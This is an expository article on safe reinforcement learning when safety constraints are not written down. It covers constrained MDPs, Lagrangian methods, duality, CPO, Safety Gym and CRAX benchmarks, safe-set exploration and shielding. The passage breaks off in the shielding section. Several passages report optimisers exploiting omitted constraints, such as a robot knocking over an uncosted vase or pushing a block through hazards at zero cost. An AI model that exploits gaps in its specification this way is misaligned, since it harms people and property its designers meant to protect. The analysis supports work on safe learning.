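# Safe Reinforcement Learning When the Constraints Are Not Explicitly Specified

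## What safe reinforcement learning needs, and what it means for a constraint to be missing

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, observes the result and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, it learns to favour actions that lead to more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on how the agent may earn that reward. For example, a robot arm should assemble its part without striking the person next to it, and a program that sets drug doses should treat the patient without giving a toxic dose. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines the field broadly, as covering problems in which it is important that the agent performs reasonably or respects safety constraints during learning, deployment or both.

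Most safe reinforcement learning methods start from a limit already written in a form the software can compute, but often nobody has written one. The designer of a driving agent may reward reaching the destination and forget about the distance to the car in front, or may know that the distance matters but have no formula for it. The agent then needs another source for the limit, such as a record of accidents, a supervisor who takes the wheel, or footage of careful drivers. How much safety that source provides depends on the assumptions behind its use.

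### Reward, cost and budget

Researchers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state and action, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent picks an action in each state. The total reward of one run is its return. Many authors discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps into the run by γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the runs that chance might produce.

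A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with one or more cost functions. A cost function c(s, a) assigns a number to each state s and action a to measure harm, and keeps that number separate from the reward. It might be 1 for every collision and 0 otherwise. Each cost function has a budget d, the largest expected total cost a policy may incur. If R(π) stands for the expected return of a policy π and C(π) for its expected total cost, the problem is:

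> maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d

With several cost functions, each has its own inequality of this kind. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) traces the framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 work. Altman showed that with finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy stays the same over time, though it may need to choose randomly between actions to meet the budget exactly. Many algorithms look for that policy by penalizing each unit of cost by an amount called the Lagrange multiplier.

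A designer could subtract a penalty for harm from the reward instead of using a separate cost function. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that no one can tell before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent behaves dangerously, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated test environments, illustrates the cost-function approach with a self-driving car. The designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises or lowers the penalty per collision until the car meets that rate.

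Ray and colleagues give another argument for separating costs from rewards, which is directly relevant when nobody has written the constraints down. A rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building. They therefore conjecture that a cost function learned in one job may carry over to the next, and that a learned reward for assembling one particular product is much less likely to.

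### Two bridges

Suppose an agent has to cross a river that has two bridges. It earns 10 for reaching the far bank and loses 1 for every step, with no discounting.

| Route | Steps | Return | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short bridge | 4 | 10 − 4 = 6 | No |
| Long bridge | 8 | 10 − 8 = 2 | Yes |

The agent has not been given the information in the last column. If it takes the short bridge with probability p, its expected return is 6p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 4p. This is largest at p = 1, so an agent that follows reward alone learns to take the short bridge every time. More training does not change this, and a better learning algorithm only reaches the same result faster. The reward describes the task correctly, since people do want to cross quickly. A known task reward like this one, which contains no information about the missing constraint, is called a nominal reward.

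Suppose the constraint is now written down as a cost of 1 for each run over the short bridge and 0 for each run over the long one. The expected cost is then p. A budget of 0 forces p = 0, so the agent takes the long bridge for a return of 2, giving up 4 points for safety. A budget of 0.25 still permits unsafe runs. The best policy chooses at random, taking the short, unsafe bridge with probability 0.25, for an expected return of 3.

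An explicit constraint therefore has two parts, a function that marks the short bridge as harmful and a numerical limit on how much harm to accept. Either can be missing. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, treat both as unknown and learn a cost function scaled so that zero is the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable.

### Hard and soft constraints, during learning and after it

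The coin-flipping policy satisfies a soft constraint, which limits expected cost and so allows some violations. A hard constraint may never be broken. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two by their budget, the limit on expected cost. If costs are never negative and the budget is zero, any run with positive cost and positive probability puts the expected cost over budget. With a larger budget, low-cost runs can offset high-cost ones. A policy with zero cost in 99 of every 100 runs and a cost of 50 in the other has an expected cost of 0.5, so it satisfies a budget of 1 even though one run far exceeds it.

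Some designers drop the average altogether and require the cost to stay below a limit at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot's motors, where exceeding the maximum torque even once can do irreversible damage. Others bound the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collected seven common formulations and worked out how they relate. One of their results makes the gap between totals and single steps look smaller than it first appears. A limit on the total cost of a run is equivalent to a limit on each step, provided that the step limit is whatever remains of the budget: a robot with an allowance of three scratches that has used up two may pick up at most one more. The gap between averages and certainties does not close so easily. Wachi and colleagues note that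 a requirement to be safe with probability 1 usually gives more safety and less reward. (Usage is loose in places. Kushwaha and colleagues sometimes write "hard constraints" for limits on expected cost.)

Algorithms also differ in when they become safe. Wachi and colleagues separate those that reach the required safety only once learning has converged from those that guarantee it during training as well. Agents that learn offline, from a fixed set of recordings, pose no risk while they train because they do not act. An agent that finds out the short bridge over the river is unsafe by walking over it may end up with a perfectly safe policy, but it has already taken the risk of crossing. Ray and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the average cost over the whole of training, so that early accidents are counted.

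Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) write in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* that an agent can avoid every undesirable state during exploration, when it tries out actions to learn, only if it has knowledge from outside. If even one crossing of the short bridge is unacceptable, someone must give the agent the relevant information before it gets there.

### Why constraints go unstated

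Earlier surveys organised the field differently. García and Fernández separated methods that change what the agent optimises from methods that change how it explores. Wachi and colleagues sorted methods by the mathematical form of the constraint, and Kushwaha and colleagues reviewed algorithms for single-agent and multi-agent CMDPs. All three surveys mostly take the cost as given, although García and Fernández also cover the use of demonstrations and teacher advice to guide exploration.

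Critics of constrained reinforcement learning object to that assumption. They argue that errors in a cost function can make an agent dangerous just as errors in a reward function can, so adding a constraint only moves the problem from one function to the other. Ray and colleagues report this objection and answer that the techniques for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs. Their answer is reasonable, but it leaves open how well such learning works when the human data are scarce or ambiguous.

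An implicit constraint is a limit that the designer wants the agent to respect but has not stated to it in usable form. The term also has a second meaning in the literature. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports a classification in which a constraint, such as one on the probability of a crash at each step, is implicit if it has no exact formula that can be checked numerically. The designer may still have stated such a constraint clearly.

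Constraints go unstated for several reasons, the most obvious being that the right constraint often depends on context. Liu and colleagues use the example of a car merging onto a highway. A small gap between cars is acceptable in decent weather with slow, dense traffic, but the gap has to be larger in bad weather with fast, sparse traffic. Any single minimum distance would be too strict for the first case or too lax for the second, and a formula that covered weather, speed and congestion would have to capture what experienced drivers judge by eye.

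Other limits are hard to express mathematically even in a fixed context. Li and colleagues give the example of uncomfortable manoeuvres in a self-driving car, which are hard to quantify and which people disagree about. Many such constraints also apply to a whole stretch of behaviour and involve trade-offs between several criteria, so checking one moment at a time would miss violations. They consider it too expensive and impractical, even for a dedicated engineering team, to write constraints that accurately reflect every safety requirement.

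Constraints can also be missing because people take them for granted. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, describe a designer who rewards a car for reaching its destination but not for keeping safety margins or avoiding aggressive driving. Designers concentrate on the task, and an optimiser then exploits the omission.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a more ordinary reason a constraint can be missing. Engineers often build a general model and later apply it to a specific setting. A general model of cars might include speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². But a particular road may have a legal limit of 100 km/h, and a particular car's engine may limit its acceleration to 4 m/s². The model lacks both limits because its builders had no particular road or car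 in mind. Scobee and Sastry count both the legal limit and the physical one as constraints because they look the same to an observer, who sees only that the car never exceeds them.

The way to supply a missing constraint depends on why it is missing. For example, a driver who could never write down the right merging distance can still demonstrate a safe merge. If a designer forgot a hazard, they can often state it in one sentence once somebody notices the omission.

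### What can stand in for the missing rule

The methods differ most in the information they use. At the river, the possibilities look like this.

| Available information | What reaches the agent |
|---|---|
| A harm signal | A cost of 1 whenever it has used the short bridge, without an explanation |
| A rule, but no full model of the environment | "Never be on an unsafe bridge", and a rough map of where each path leads |
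| A person who intervenes or labels | Someone who stops it at the short bridge, or marks recorded crossings as safe or unsafe |
| Demonstrations | Recordings of local people, all of whom take the long bridge |
| Comparisons | The judgement that a long crossing was safer than a short one |
| A flawed reward function | The 10 and the −1, and the fact that their author was thinking of other rivers |
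| Ordinary language | The sentence "Stay off the old bridge" |

A harm signal requires someone to decide what counts as harm and an instrument or simulator to detect it, so damage that nobody measures has no influence on the agent. In the usual set-up, a person also chooses the budget. The agent does not need to know why the short bridge is dangerous, but it generally has to trigger the harm signal, or have records of others triggering it, before it can learn anything about the danger.

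When there is a rule but no model of the environment, the constraint is explicit, but it is not known which actions would satisfy it. Alshiekh and colleagues write rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. One of their examples forbids closing a valve within three seconds of opening it. A shield, a component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions, then enforces the rule. A car heading for a cliff must brake long before the edge, so designing a shield for it requires knowing from which speeds and distances braking still works. A coarse model of the environment is enough for this, as long as it errs on the side of caution and covers everything the real environment might do. If the model leaves out slippery roads, the proof of safety doesn't apply to them.

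People who intervene or label must recognise danger, and those who intervene must do so in time, but they need not be good at the task. García and Fernández describe teachers who advise an agent without being experts, in some methods when the agent asks for help and in others when the teacher sees a need. Someone who cannot operate a machine well enough to give a good demonstration may still know when to stop it, which Liu and colleagues mention as an advantage of interventions over demonstrations. People can also label whole runs afterwards, though such a label does not identify the step that made the run unsafe.

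Demonstrations require more assumptions. The local people at the river took the long bridge for a return of 2 when the short bridge would have given them 6, and the natural explanation is that something rules out the short bridge. Scobee and Sastry formalise this reasoning with the maximum entropy model, in which runs with higher returns are exponentially more likely. The inference works only if the observer knows what reward the demonstrators were pursuing, they pursued it reasonably well, and none of them broke the constraint. If the locals like the view from the long bridge, the observer has the reward wrong and will infer a prohibition that does not exist. If even one person in the recordings takes the short bridge, the method as Scobee and Sastry define it cannot infer that the bridge is forbidden, because it rejects any constraint that a demonstration violates.

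The first of these assumptions stems from a problem of identifiability, which is whether the data single out one constraint or fit several equally well. Liu and colleagues note that many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour, and that most algorithms avoid this problem by assuming the reward is observable. Recordings of bad behaviour can narrow the choice. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) proposes learning from good and bad examples together. In a text-based game, one of its illustrations, a bad example might be a sequence of moves that ends with the player drinking poison. This assumes that somebody has already made the mistake, or acted it out, where it did no real damage.

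Comparisons are easier for annotators, who look at two runs and pick the better one. But comparisons mainly give the order of the runs, while a CMDP needs the size of each cost because its budget applies to an average. Suppose three runs have true costs of 0, 1 and 50, and a model learns costs of 0, 1 and 2. The model ranks the runs correctly, but if a policy produces them equally often, its true average cost is 17 and its learned average is 1. The policy therefore exceeds a budget of 5 while appearing to meet it. Li and colleagues argue that this is a realistic danger because a robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to get into further trouble. This gives true costs a long tail of very bad runs, which the standard statistical model of preferences tends to miss.

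Comparisons also mix safety with people's other preferences. Lin and Brown point out that earlier methods needed the two separated in advance, either through a known task reward or through separate judgements of the task and of safety. Safe RLHF, a method for training language models, uses separate judgements. Lin and Brown instead assume that people with different goals share a standard of safety, and they prove that this standard shows up in the data if it is strong enough. Let L be the number of steps in a run and m the largest absolute reward that anyone's personal goal gives for one step. Two runs can then differ by at most 2Lm in personal reward. If a single unsafe step lowers everyone's total reward by more than that, every user prefers every safe run to every unsafe one, whatever their goals. Whether real people care so much more about safety than about their goals is an empirical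 question, and for mild hazards it seems doubtful.

An agent can use a flawed reward function as evidence about what its author wanted, as long as it doesn't treat the function as a complete statement of those wishes. This assumes that the reward led to good behaviour in the situations the author had in mind. An agent that knows which situations those were can become cautious outside them. At the river, it would have to notice that the author had never seen a bridge like the short one. That would be a reason to hesitate, but not proof of danger, and the agent would hesitate just as much at a new bridge that was sound.

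Ordinary language is the easiest of these sources for most people to provide. Wachi and colleagues consider it promising for real systems, given the progress of large language models. A person can say "Stay off the old bridge" without writing a cost function, collecting recordings or waiting for an accident, but the speaker has to think to mention the bridge, and the agent has to be able to tell which bridge is the old one.

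## Safety Gym: harm is measured, but its cause is not described

The most direct substitute for a missing rule is a signal that arrives whenever the agent does harm. Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments that OpenAI released in November 2019, provides such a signal. A robot moves around a cluttered floor, and at every step the simulator returns a cost of 1 if the robot has just done something unsafe and 0 otherwise. The agent gets no description of what was unsafe, so it has to learn from experience which objects and places to avoid.

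### Robots, tasks and hazards

Ray and colleagues built three robots. Point moves on a plane, with one control for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two driven wheels, which the agent must coordinate to steer. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, so the agent has to learn to walk as well as to stay safe. Each robot can be given one of three tasks: reach a series of goal positions, press a series of highlighted buttons, or push a box to a series of goals.

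Five kinds of object can produce a cost. Hazards are circles on the ground that the robot can enter without resistance, vases are small blocks it should not touch or move, pillars are rigid barriers, and gremlins are moving objects it must avoid. In the button task, pressing a wrong button also counts as harm. The robot perceives all of these through a simulated distance sensor with separate readings for each kind of object. It can therefore tell a vase from a pillar, but the readings don't indicate that either is harmful. The simulator can report a separate cost for each kind, but Ray and colleagues merged them into a single cost of 0 or 1 for their experiments.

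Safety Gym's 18 test environments combine three robots, three tasks and two densities of unsafe objects. The simulator rearranges the objects at the start of every run, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising one safe path. A run lasts 1,000 steps and the limit on expected total cost is 25, so an agent can cause harm in 2.5% of its steps on average and still satisfy the constraint. The experimenters chose the limit of 25 because the simulator supplies only the costs.

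### The Lagrangian method

With a cost signal and a budget, the agent faces a CMDP: it should maximise its expected return R(π) while keeping its expected cost C(π) at or below d. Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a single number and have no place for an inequality. The Lagrangian method replaces the inequality with a charge for cost:

> L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

Here λ, which is never negative, is the Lagrange multiplier, the price per unit of cost. Imagine an opponent who sees the policy and then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy is over budget, the bracket is positive and the opponent can push L down without limit by raising λ. If the policy is within budget, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L equal to the return. The best policy against this opponent is therefore the best policy within the budget:

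> maximise over π the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ)

Algorithms usually work on the problem in the opposite order, known as the dual problem. They set the price first and let the agent respond to it:

> minimise over λ ≥ 0 the maximum over π of L(π, λ)

This order is convenient because, once λ is fixed, λd is a constant and the rest of L is the expected total of r(s, a) − λc(s, a). That is an ordinary reward, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can handle the inner maximisation. The method then alternates between two updates:

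1. Policy update: hold λ fixed and improve the policy on the reward r − λc.
2. Multiplier update: run the policy, estimate C(π), and replace λ with max(0, λ + α(C(π) − d)), where α is a step size.

The second update is gradient descent on λ, since the slope of L with respect to λ is −(C(π) − d). It raises λ while C(π) exceeds the limit d and lowers λ while C(π) is below it.

Suppose the short bridge in the two-bridge example has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.1. An agent that takes the short bridge with probability p has an expected return of 2 + 4p and an expected cost of p, so L = 2 + 4p − λ(p − 0.1) = 2 + 0.1λ + (4 − λ)p.

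| Price λ | Agent's best response | Resulting L |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Always short (p = 1) | 6 − 0.9λ |
| Exactly 4 | Any p | 2.4 |
| Above 4 | Always long (p = 0) | 2 + 0.1λ |

The smallest value in the last column is 2.4, at λ = 4. Solving the constrained problem directly gives the same number, because the best policy within budget takes the short bridge 10% of the time, for a return of 2 + 0.4 = 2.4. The multiplier is 4 because switching a crossing from the long bridge to the short one gains 4 points.

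In 1,000 crossings, this optimal agent will use the unsafe bridge about 100 times and still satisfy the constraint. A soft constraint limits unsafe crossings but doesn't forbid them, so a designer who finds that unacceptable has to change the budget or the form of the constraint.

### Why the dual problem has no gap

Reversing the order of the two players is not always harmless. In general the dual problem gives a value at least as high as the original, and the difference between them is the duality gap. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare. (A budget of zero fails the second condition when costs are never negative, so the theorem does not cover that form of hard constraint.)

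The result is not obvious because return and cost are complicated functions of the policy. Changing an action in one state changes which states the agent visits later. The proof therefore describes a policy by its occupation measure, the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair. Return and cost are weighted sums of these shares, and for any mixture of two policies' shares, there is a policy with exactly those shares.

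At the river, one policy has cost 0 and return 2, and another has cost 1 and return 6. Mixing them gives every point on the straight line between these two, so the best return for a budget d between 0 and 1 is 2 + 4d. In larger problems the graph of best return against budget may curve, but it can only bend downwards, because mixtures fill any dip. A straight line can therefore touch the graph at the chosen budget and lie on or above it everywhere else, and the slope of that line is the right multiplier. Without mixtures, the argument fails. If the agent had to choose one bridge permanently, its best return for a budget of 0.1 would be 2, while the dual value would still be 2.4, a gap of 0.4.

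Paternain and colleagues also show that the duality gap stays small when the policy is represented by a neural network that can closely approximate any policy. They tested the theory on a grid world with two bridges, from which the river example takes its rewards. The gap effectively vanished when they computed the best route exactly for each penalty weight, and shrank more slowly when they took a single learning step per weight. The zero-gap result depends on fixed transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a counterexample in which uncertainty about those probabilities produces a gap.

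None of this protects anyone while the agent is learning. The theorem compares the values of two optimisation problems and doesn't cover the policies the agent uses during training. Suppose the river agent starts with λ = 0, finds the best policy for the current λ in each round of training, and uses a step size of 0.6. For the first eight rounds, every run crosses the unsafe bridge while λ rises from 0 to 4.32. The agent then uses the long bridge for six rounds. After that, it repeats a cycle of one round on the unsafe bridge and nine on the long one. In the long run, exactly 10% of runs cross the unsafe bridge, but no round uses the optimal policy. Whenever training stops, the resulting agent either always takes the unsafe bridge or never does.

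Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trace this behaviour to the tie at the optimal multiplier, where the best policy is only one of many that maximise L. They prove that continuing to switch policies satisfies the constraints on average over time, with near-optimal reward, even though the individual policies may violate them. They therefore give the policy the current multiplier as an extra input and keep updating the multiplier after training. The policy then switches by design, but the constraints are still guaranteed to hold only as a long-run average.

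### Constrained policy optimization

An alternative is to keep every intermediate policy close to the budget. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced an algorithm, CPO, that does this by limiting how far the policy can move in one update. From runs of the current policy, CPO estimates how a small change would affect return and cost. It then picks the change with the largest estimated gain in return that keeps the estimated cost within budget and the new policy's choice of actions close to the old one's. The limit on how much the choice of actions can change defines a trust region, where the estimates are reliable. CPO computes the multiplier afresh at each update, whereas the Lagrangian method adjusts it gradually. If the policy has gone over budget and no permitted step would bring it back, CPO ignores reward and takes a step to reduce cost.

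Achiam and colleagues prove a worst-case bound on the cost of the next policy:

> C(next policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ is the size of the trust region, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest expected change in long-run cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action. The bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it allows an excess of 140, although an agent that incurred a cost of 1 at every step forever would have a discounted total of only 100. The practical algorithm also approximates the update that the theorem covers, so its safety must largely be tested by experiment.

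CPO did better in the first experiments. On simulated robots that had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or collect apples without touching bombs, it brought cost almost directly to the limit, while a Lagrangian method often overshot or overcorrected. Achiam and colleagues also tried fixed penalties, and found that a four-legged robot ignored the constraint when the penalty was 1 per unit of cost and never learned to earn any reward when it was 5.

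The ranking changed in Safety Gym, where Ray and colleagues compared CPO with two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, each with and without a Lagrange multiplier. These averages cover all 18 environments and are scaled so that unconstrained PPO scores 1, then rounded to two decimals.

| Method | Return | Final cost above budget | Average cost per step over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, unconstrained | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
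| TRPO, unconstrained | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO earned far more reward than the Lagrangian methods, but it exceeded the safety limit by 0.59 times as much as an unconstrained agent did, compared with about 0.02 times for the Lagrangian methods. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors, which matter more in these harder environments. The comparison is limited because they used three random seeds per environment, tuned the settings by hand, and left out a learned predictor of failures that most of the original CPO experiments had used. Still, a difference this large is hard to attribute to luck.

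The Lagrangian methods gave up much of their return to comply with the constraint. With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian scored a return of 0.0 and TRPO-Lagrangian 0.054, so they roughly met the budget by failing at the task. They also caused about a quarter as much harm during training as unconstrained PPO. Ray and colleagues see this as a basic limit, because an agent that neither stores past experience nor builds a model of its surroundings has to keep having accidents to learn from them.

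### Growing a set of safe states

Some methods try to avoid even the first accident. Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, take the example of a Mars rover, which lands without detailed images of the terrain and has to judge the ground as it drives. An unknown function g gives each state a safety value, with higher values safer, and the rover must keep g(s) at or above a threshold h at every step. Their method relies on four assumptions:

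- The rover starts in a set of states that it already knows to be safe.
- The function g is smooth, so nearby states have similar values. In particular, g changes by at most a known amount L per unit of distance.
- The rover gets a reading of g, with some noise, at the states it visits.
- There are finitely many states, and each action leads to one definite next state.

Without the first assumption the rover could not justify any opening move, and without the second a reading in one place would say nothing about the next. The method feeds the readings into a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a function at unvisited points and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. For each state s this gives a cautious estimate l(s), the lower end of a confidence interval. A new state s can join the safe set if some state s′ already in the set satisfies:

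> l(s′) − L × distance(s, s′) ≥ h

Suppose the threshold is 0, the cautious estimate at the rover's position is 6, and g can change by at most 2 per metre. Every point within 3 metres then passes the test. The rover can drive to the edge of that circle and take another reading, and if the cautious estimate there is 4, the safe area extends another 2 metres. A new state must also be reachable from the safe set and have a safe way back, so that the rover does not enter a hollow it cannot leave.

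Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) had already proved, in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, that such a method can explore everything it can safely reach without breaking the constraint. Wachi and Sui's algorithm also seeks reward, by first expanding the safe set and then maximising return inside it. They prove that with high probability the result is both safe and close to optimal.

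These guarantees are much stronger than anything available in Safety Gym, but they depend on the assumptions. If the ground can change faster than L allows, the safe set may include a cliff. Safety Gym's cost signal would not meet the smoothness condition because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard, without warning. The method needs a sensor that measures how close the danger is, as a tilt sensor does on a slope. Sag that increases with each step would give a similar measurement on a bridge, but some bridges hold firm until they collapse.

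### Benchmarks and violations in 2025 and 2026

Safety Gym's main successor, *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), keeps the navigation tasks and adds running robots with a speed limit. As Li and colleagues describe, each step over that limit incurs a cost of 1. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, still uses Safety Gym's cost limit of 25, and includes CPO among the methods it compares. Two benchmarks from 2025 extend the range of problems to a first-person shooter game (HASARD) and operations research (SafeOR-Gym).

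Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest recent comparison in *CRAX*. At its peak, their simulator runs 25 to 180 times as fast as Safety-Gymnasium, which let them train seven constrained methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten seeds each. They count a method as safe on a task if its final policy has an average cost per run below 25. The table gives the unconstrained baseline and three of the seven methods. P3O raises a penalty when the policy breaks the constraint, and FOCOPS, like CPO, limits the size of each policy change.

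| Method | Safe tasks, level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Highest safe reward (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, unconstrained | 25% | 12% | 0% | 2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 88% | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| FOCOPS | 75% | 88% | 88% | 6 |
| P3O | 62% | 75% | 75% | 8 |

The trade-off from 2019 remains. PPO-Lagrangian is the most reliably safe but rarely the best at the task, while P3O most often earns the highest safe reward but ends over budget on more than a quarter of the tasks. Tomilin and colleagues also tested PPO-Lagrangian with budgets of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the budget reduced reward substantially more than loosening it by the same amount increased reward, which fits the downward-bending graph in the duality proof.

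*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that many benchmark studies report only the return and cost of the finished policy. These final scores leave out much of the harm, which happens during training. Tomilin and colleagues measured violations during training for four methods. On a task where a humanoid robot has to run below a speed limit, all four ended within budget, but three had exceeded it during training, and P3O's average excess was larger than the entire budget. The fourth, FOCOPS, stayed within budget but barely learned to run. When the agents had to learn from images instead of direct sensor readings, no method learned a useful policy on five of the eight tasks, and on the other three they earned less reward and had more trouble meeting the budget.

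Methods that learn a model of the environment are reducing accidents during training, as Ray and colleagues had hoped. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports at least 100 times fewer accumulated training failures than established methods, with similar or better performance, on a two-legged walker and a cart that balances a pole. *CAPSULE* (2026), which first trains its model on recorded data, had the fewest violations on a one-legged hopping robot. TRPO-Lagrangian had the most violations on that robot and earned more reward by exceeding the limits. These results come from small sets of simulated tasks and do not show that the methods prevent all failures.

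### Who builds the sensor

Measuring harm in a simulator takes no extra work, because the software that places a vase on the floor also registers when the robot touches it. In a real building, somebody would have to decide that vases matter and then install something that detects a knock. Instruments can measure speed, torque and slope well enough, but they are poorly suited to detecting that a robot has frightened a passer-by, so a person may have to label such events.

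Even in a simulator, some harm can go unmeasured. In the easier version of Safety Gym's goal task, there is a vase among the hazards, but hitting it has no cost, so an agent could knock it over in every run and still have a total cost of zero. The pushing task in *CRAX* has a similar omission. It assigns a cost only when the robot itself enters a hazard, so a policy that steers the robot around every hazard while pushing the block through them also has a total cost of zero.

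## Shielding: a written safety rule enforced on a learning agent

The agents in Safety Gym learn which actions are harmful by taking them. If someone can state the safety rule beforehand, a shield can check each action against the rule before the agent carries it out. Alshiekh and colleagues built their shield from a rule in temporal logic and a rough model of how the environment responds to actions. Such a shield needs no cost signal, and it starts protecting the agent at the first step of training.

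### From a rule to an automaton

One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out every second, and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second. The agent has to learn to operate the valve with the least energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

Linear temporal logic, the version they use, adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". Half of the valve rule reads:

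> G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

In words, whenever the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it stays closed for the two steps after that. At one step per second, it stays closed for at least three seconds.

The method covers only rules whose violations happen at a definite moment and cannot be undone. It can enforce "the tank never overflows" but not "the tank is eventually full", because a tank that has stayed half empty for a year might still fill up tomorrow.

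Software then translates the formula into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that reads events one at a time. The automaton for the valve rule tracks whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been that way for one second, two seconds or longer. If the valve switches too early, the automaton moves to an error state.

### Finding the actions that keep the agent safe

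The automaton detects a violation only when it happens, which is too late. To look ahead, the shield also needs a model of the environment. The model of the tank contains every possible change in water level from one second to the next and leaves out the heater and its energy use.

Alshiekh and colleagues combine the automaton and the model into a game between two players. On each turn, the environment player picks any water level that the model allows, and the agent player then sets the valve. The agent player loses if the rule is ever broken. For the tank this game has 602 states, and an algorithm solves it backwards:

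1. Mark every state that breaks the rule as losing.
2. Mark a state as losing if the environment player can force the game from there into a losing state on the next turn.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds no more states.

The unmarked states form the winning region, from which the agent can follow the rule forever. The shield permits an action only if every next state that the model allows is in that region.

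In the tank, the shield never lets the agent open the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, during which the level can rise by 6 litres, and from 94 litres that would reach the limit of 100. Once closed, it must stay closed for three seconds, during which the level can fall by 3 litres. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield therefore opens the valve and keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres. Both thresholds follow from the rule and the model together, although the designer wrote neither into the rule. Deriving such thresholds is the most useful thing a shield adds to a written constraint.

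The shield provably always leaves the agent at least one action and enforces the rule as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. It also provably interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment that fits the model and the observations so far could cause a violation after it, whatever the agent did next. That environment may not be the real one, so a coarser model usually means more blocking.

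### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. A post-posed shield, or post-shield, lets the agent choose and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, note that a pre-shield requires a learning algorithm that accepts a changing list of actions. A post-shield works with any algorithm, even an agent that has finished learning, but its corrections can bias what the agent learns.

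The bias arises because the agent proposed one action and the environment responded to another. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to handle this. The learning algorithm can penalise the proposed action, which teaches the agent to avoid it but doesn't guarantee that it always will. Or it can credit the proposed action with the reward that the replacement earned, in which case the agent may keep proposing unsafe actions indefinitely because it is rewarded for them. Either way, the shield has to stay in place after training. The agent can also submit a ranking of several actions. The shield then takes the first safe one, and the agent can learn about all the rejected ones at once.

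### The first experiments

They tested shields on five small problems.

| Problem | Rule | Time to build the shield | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9×9 grid | No crashes, and at most two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s | No violations, faster learning |
| Robot on a 15×9 grid | No crashes into walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 s | No violations, faster learning |
| Car driving around a block | No crashes into walls | 2 s | No crashes, faster learning |
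| *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not early without a rescued diver | Not reported | No violations, similar score |
| Water tank | The rules above | Under 1 s | Best policy reached sooner |

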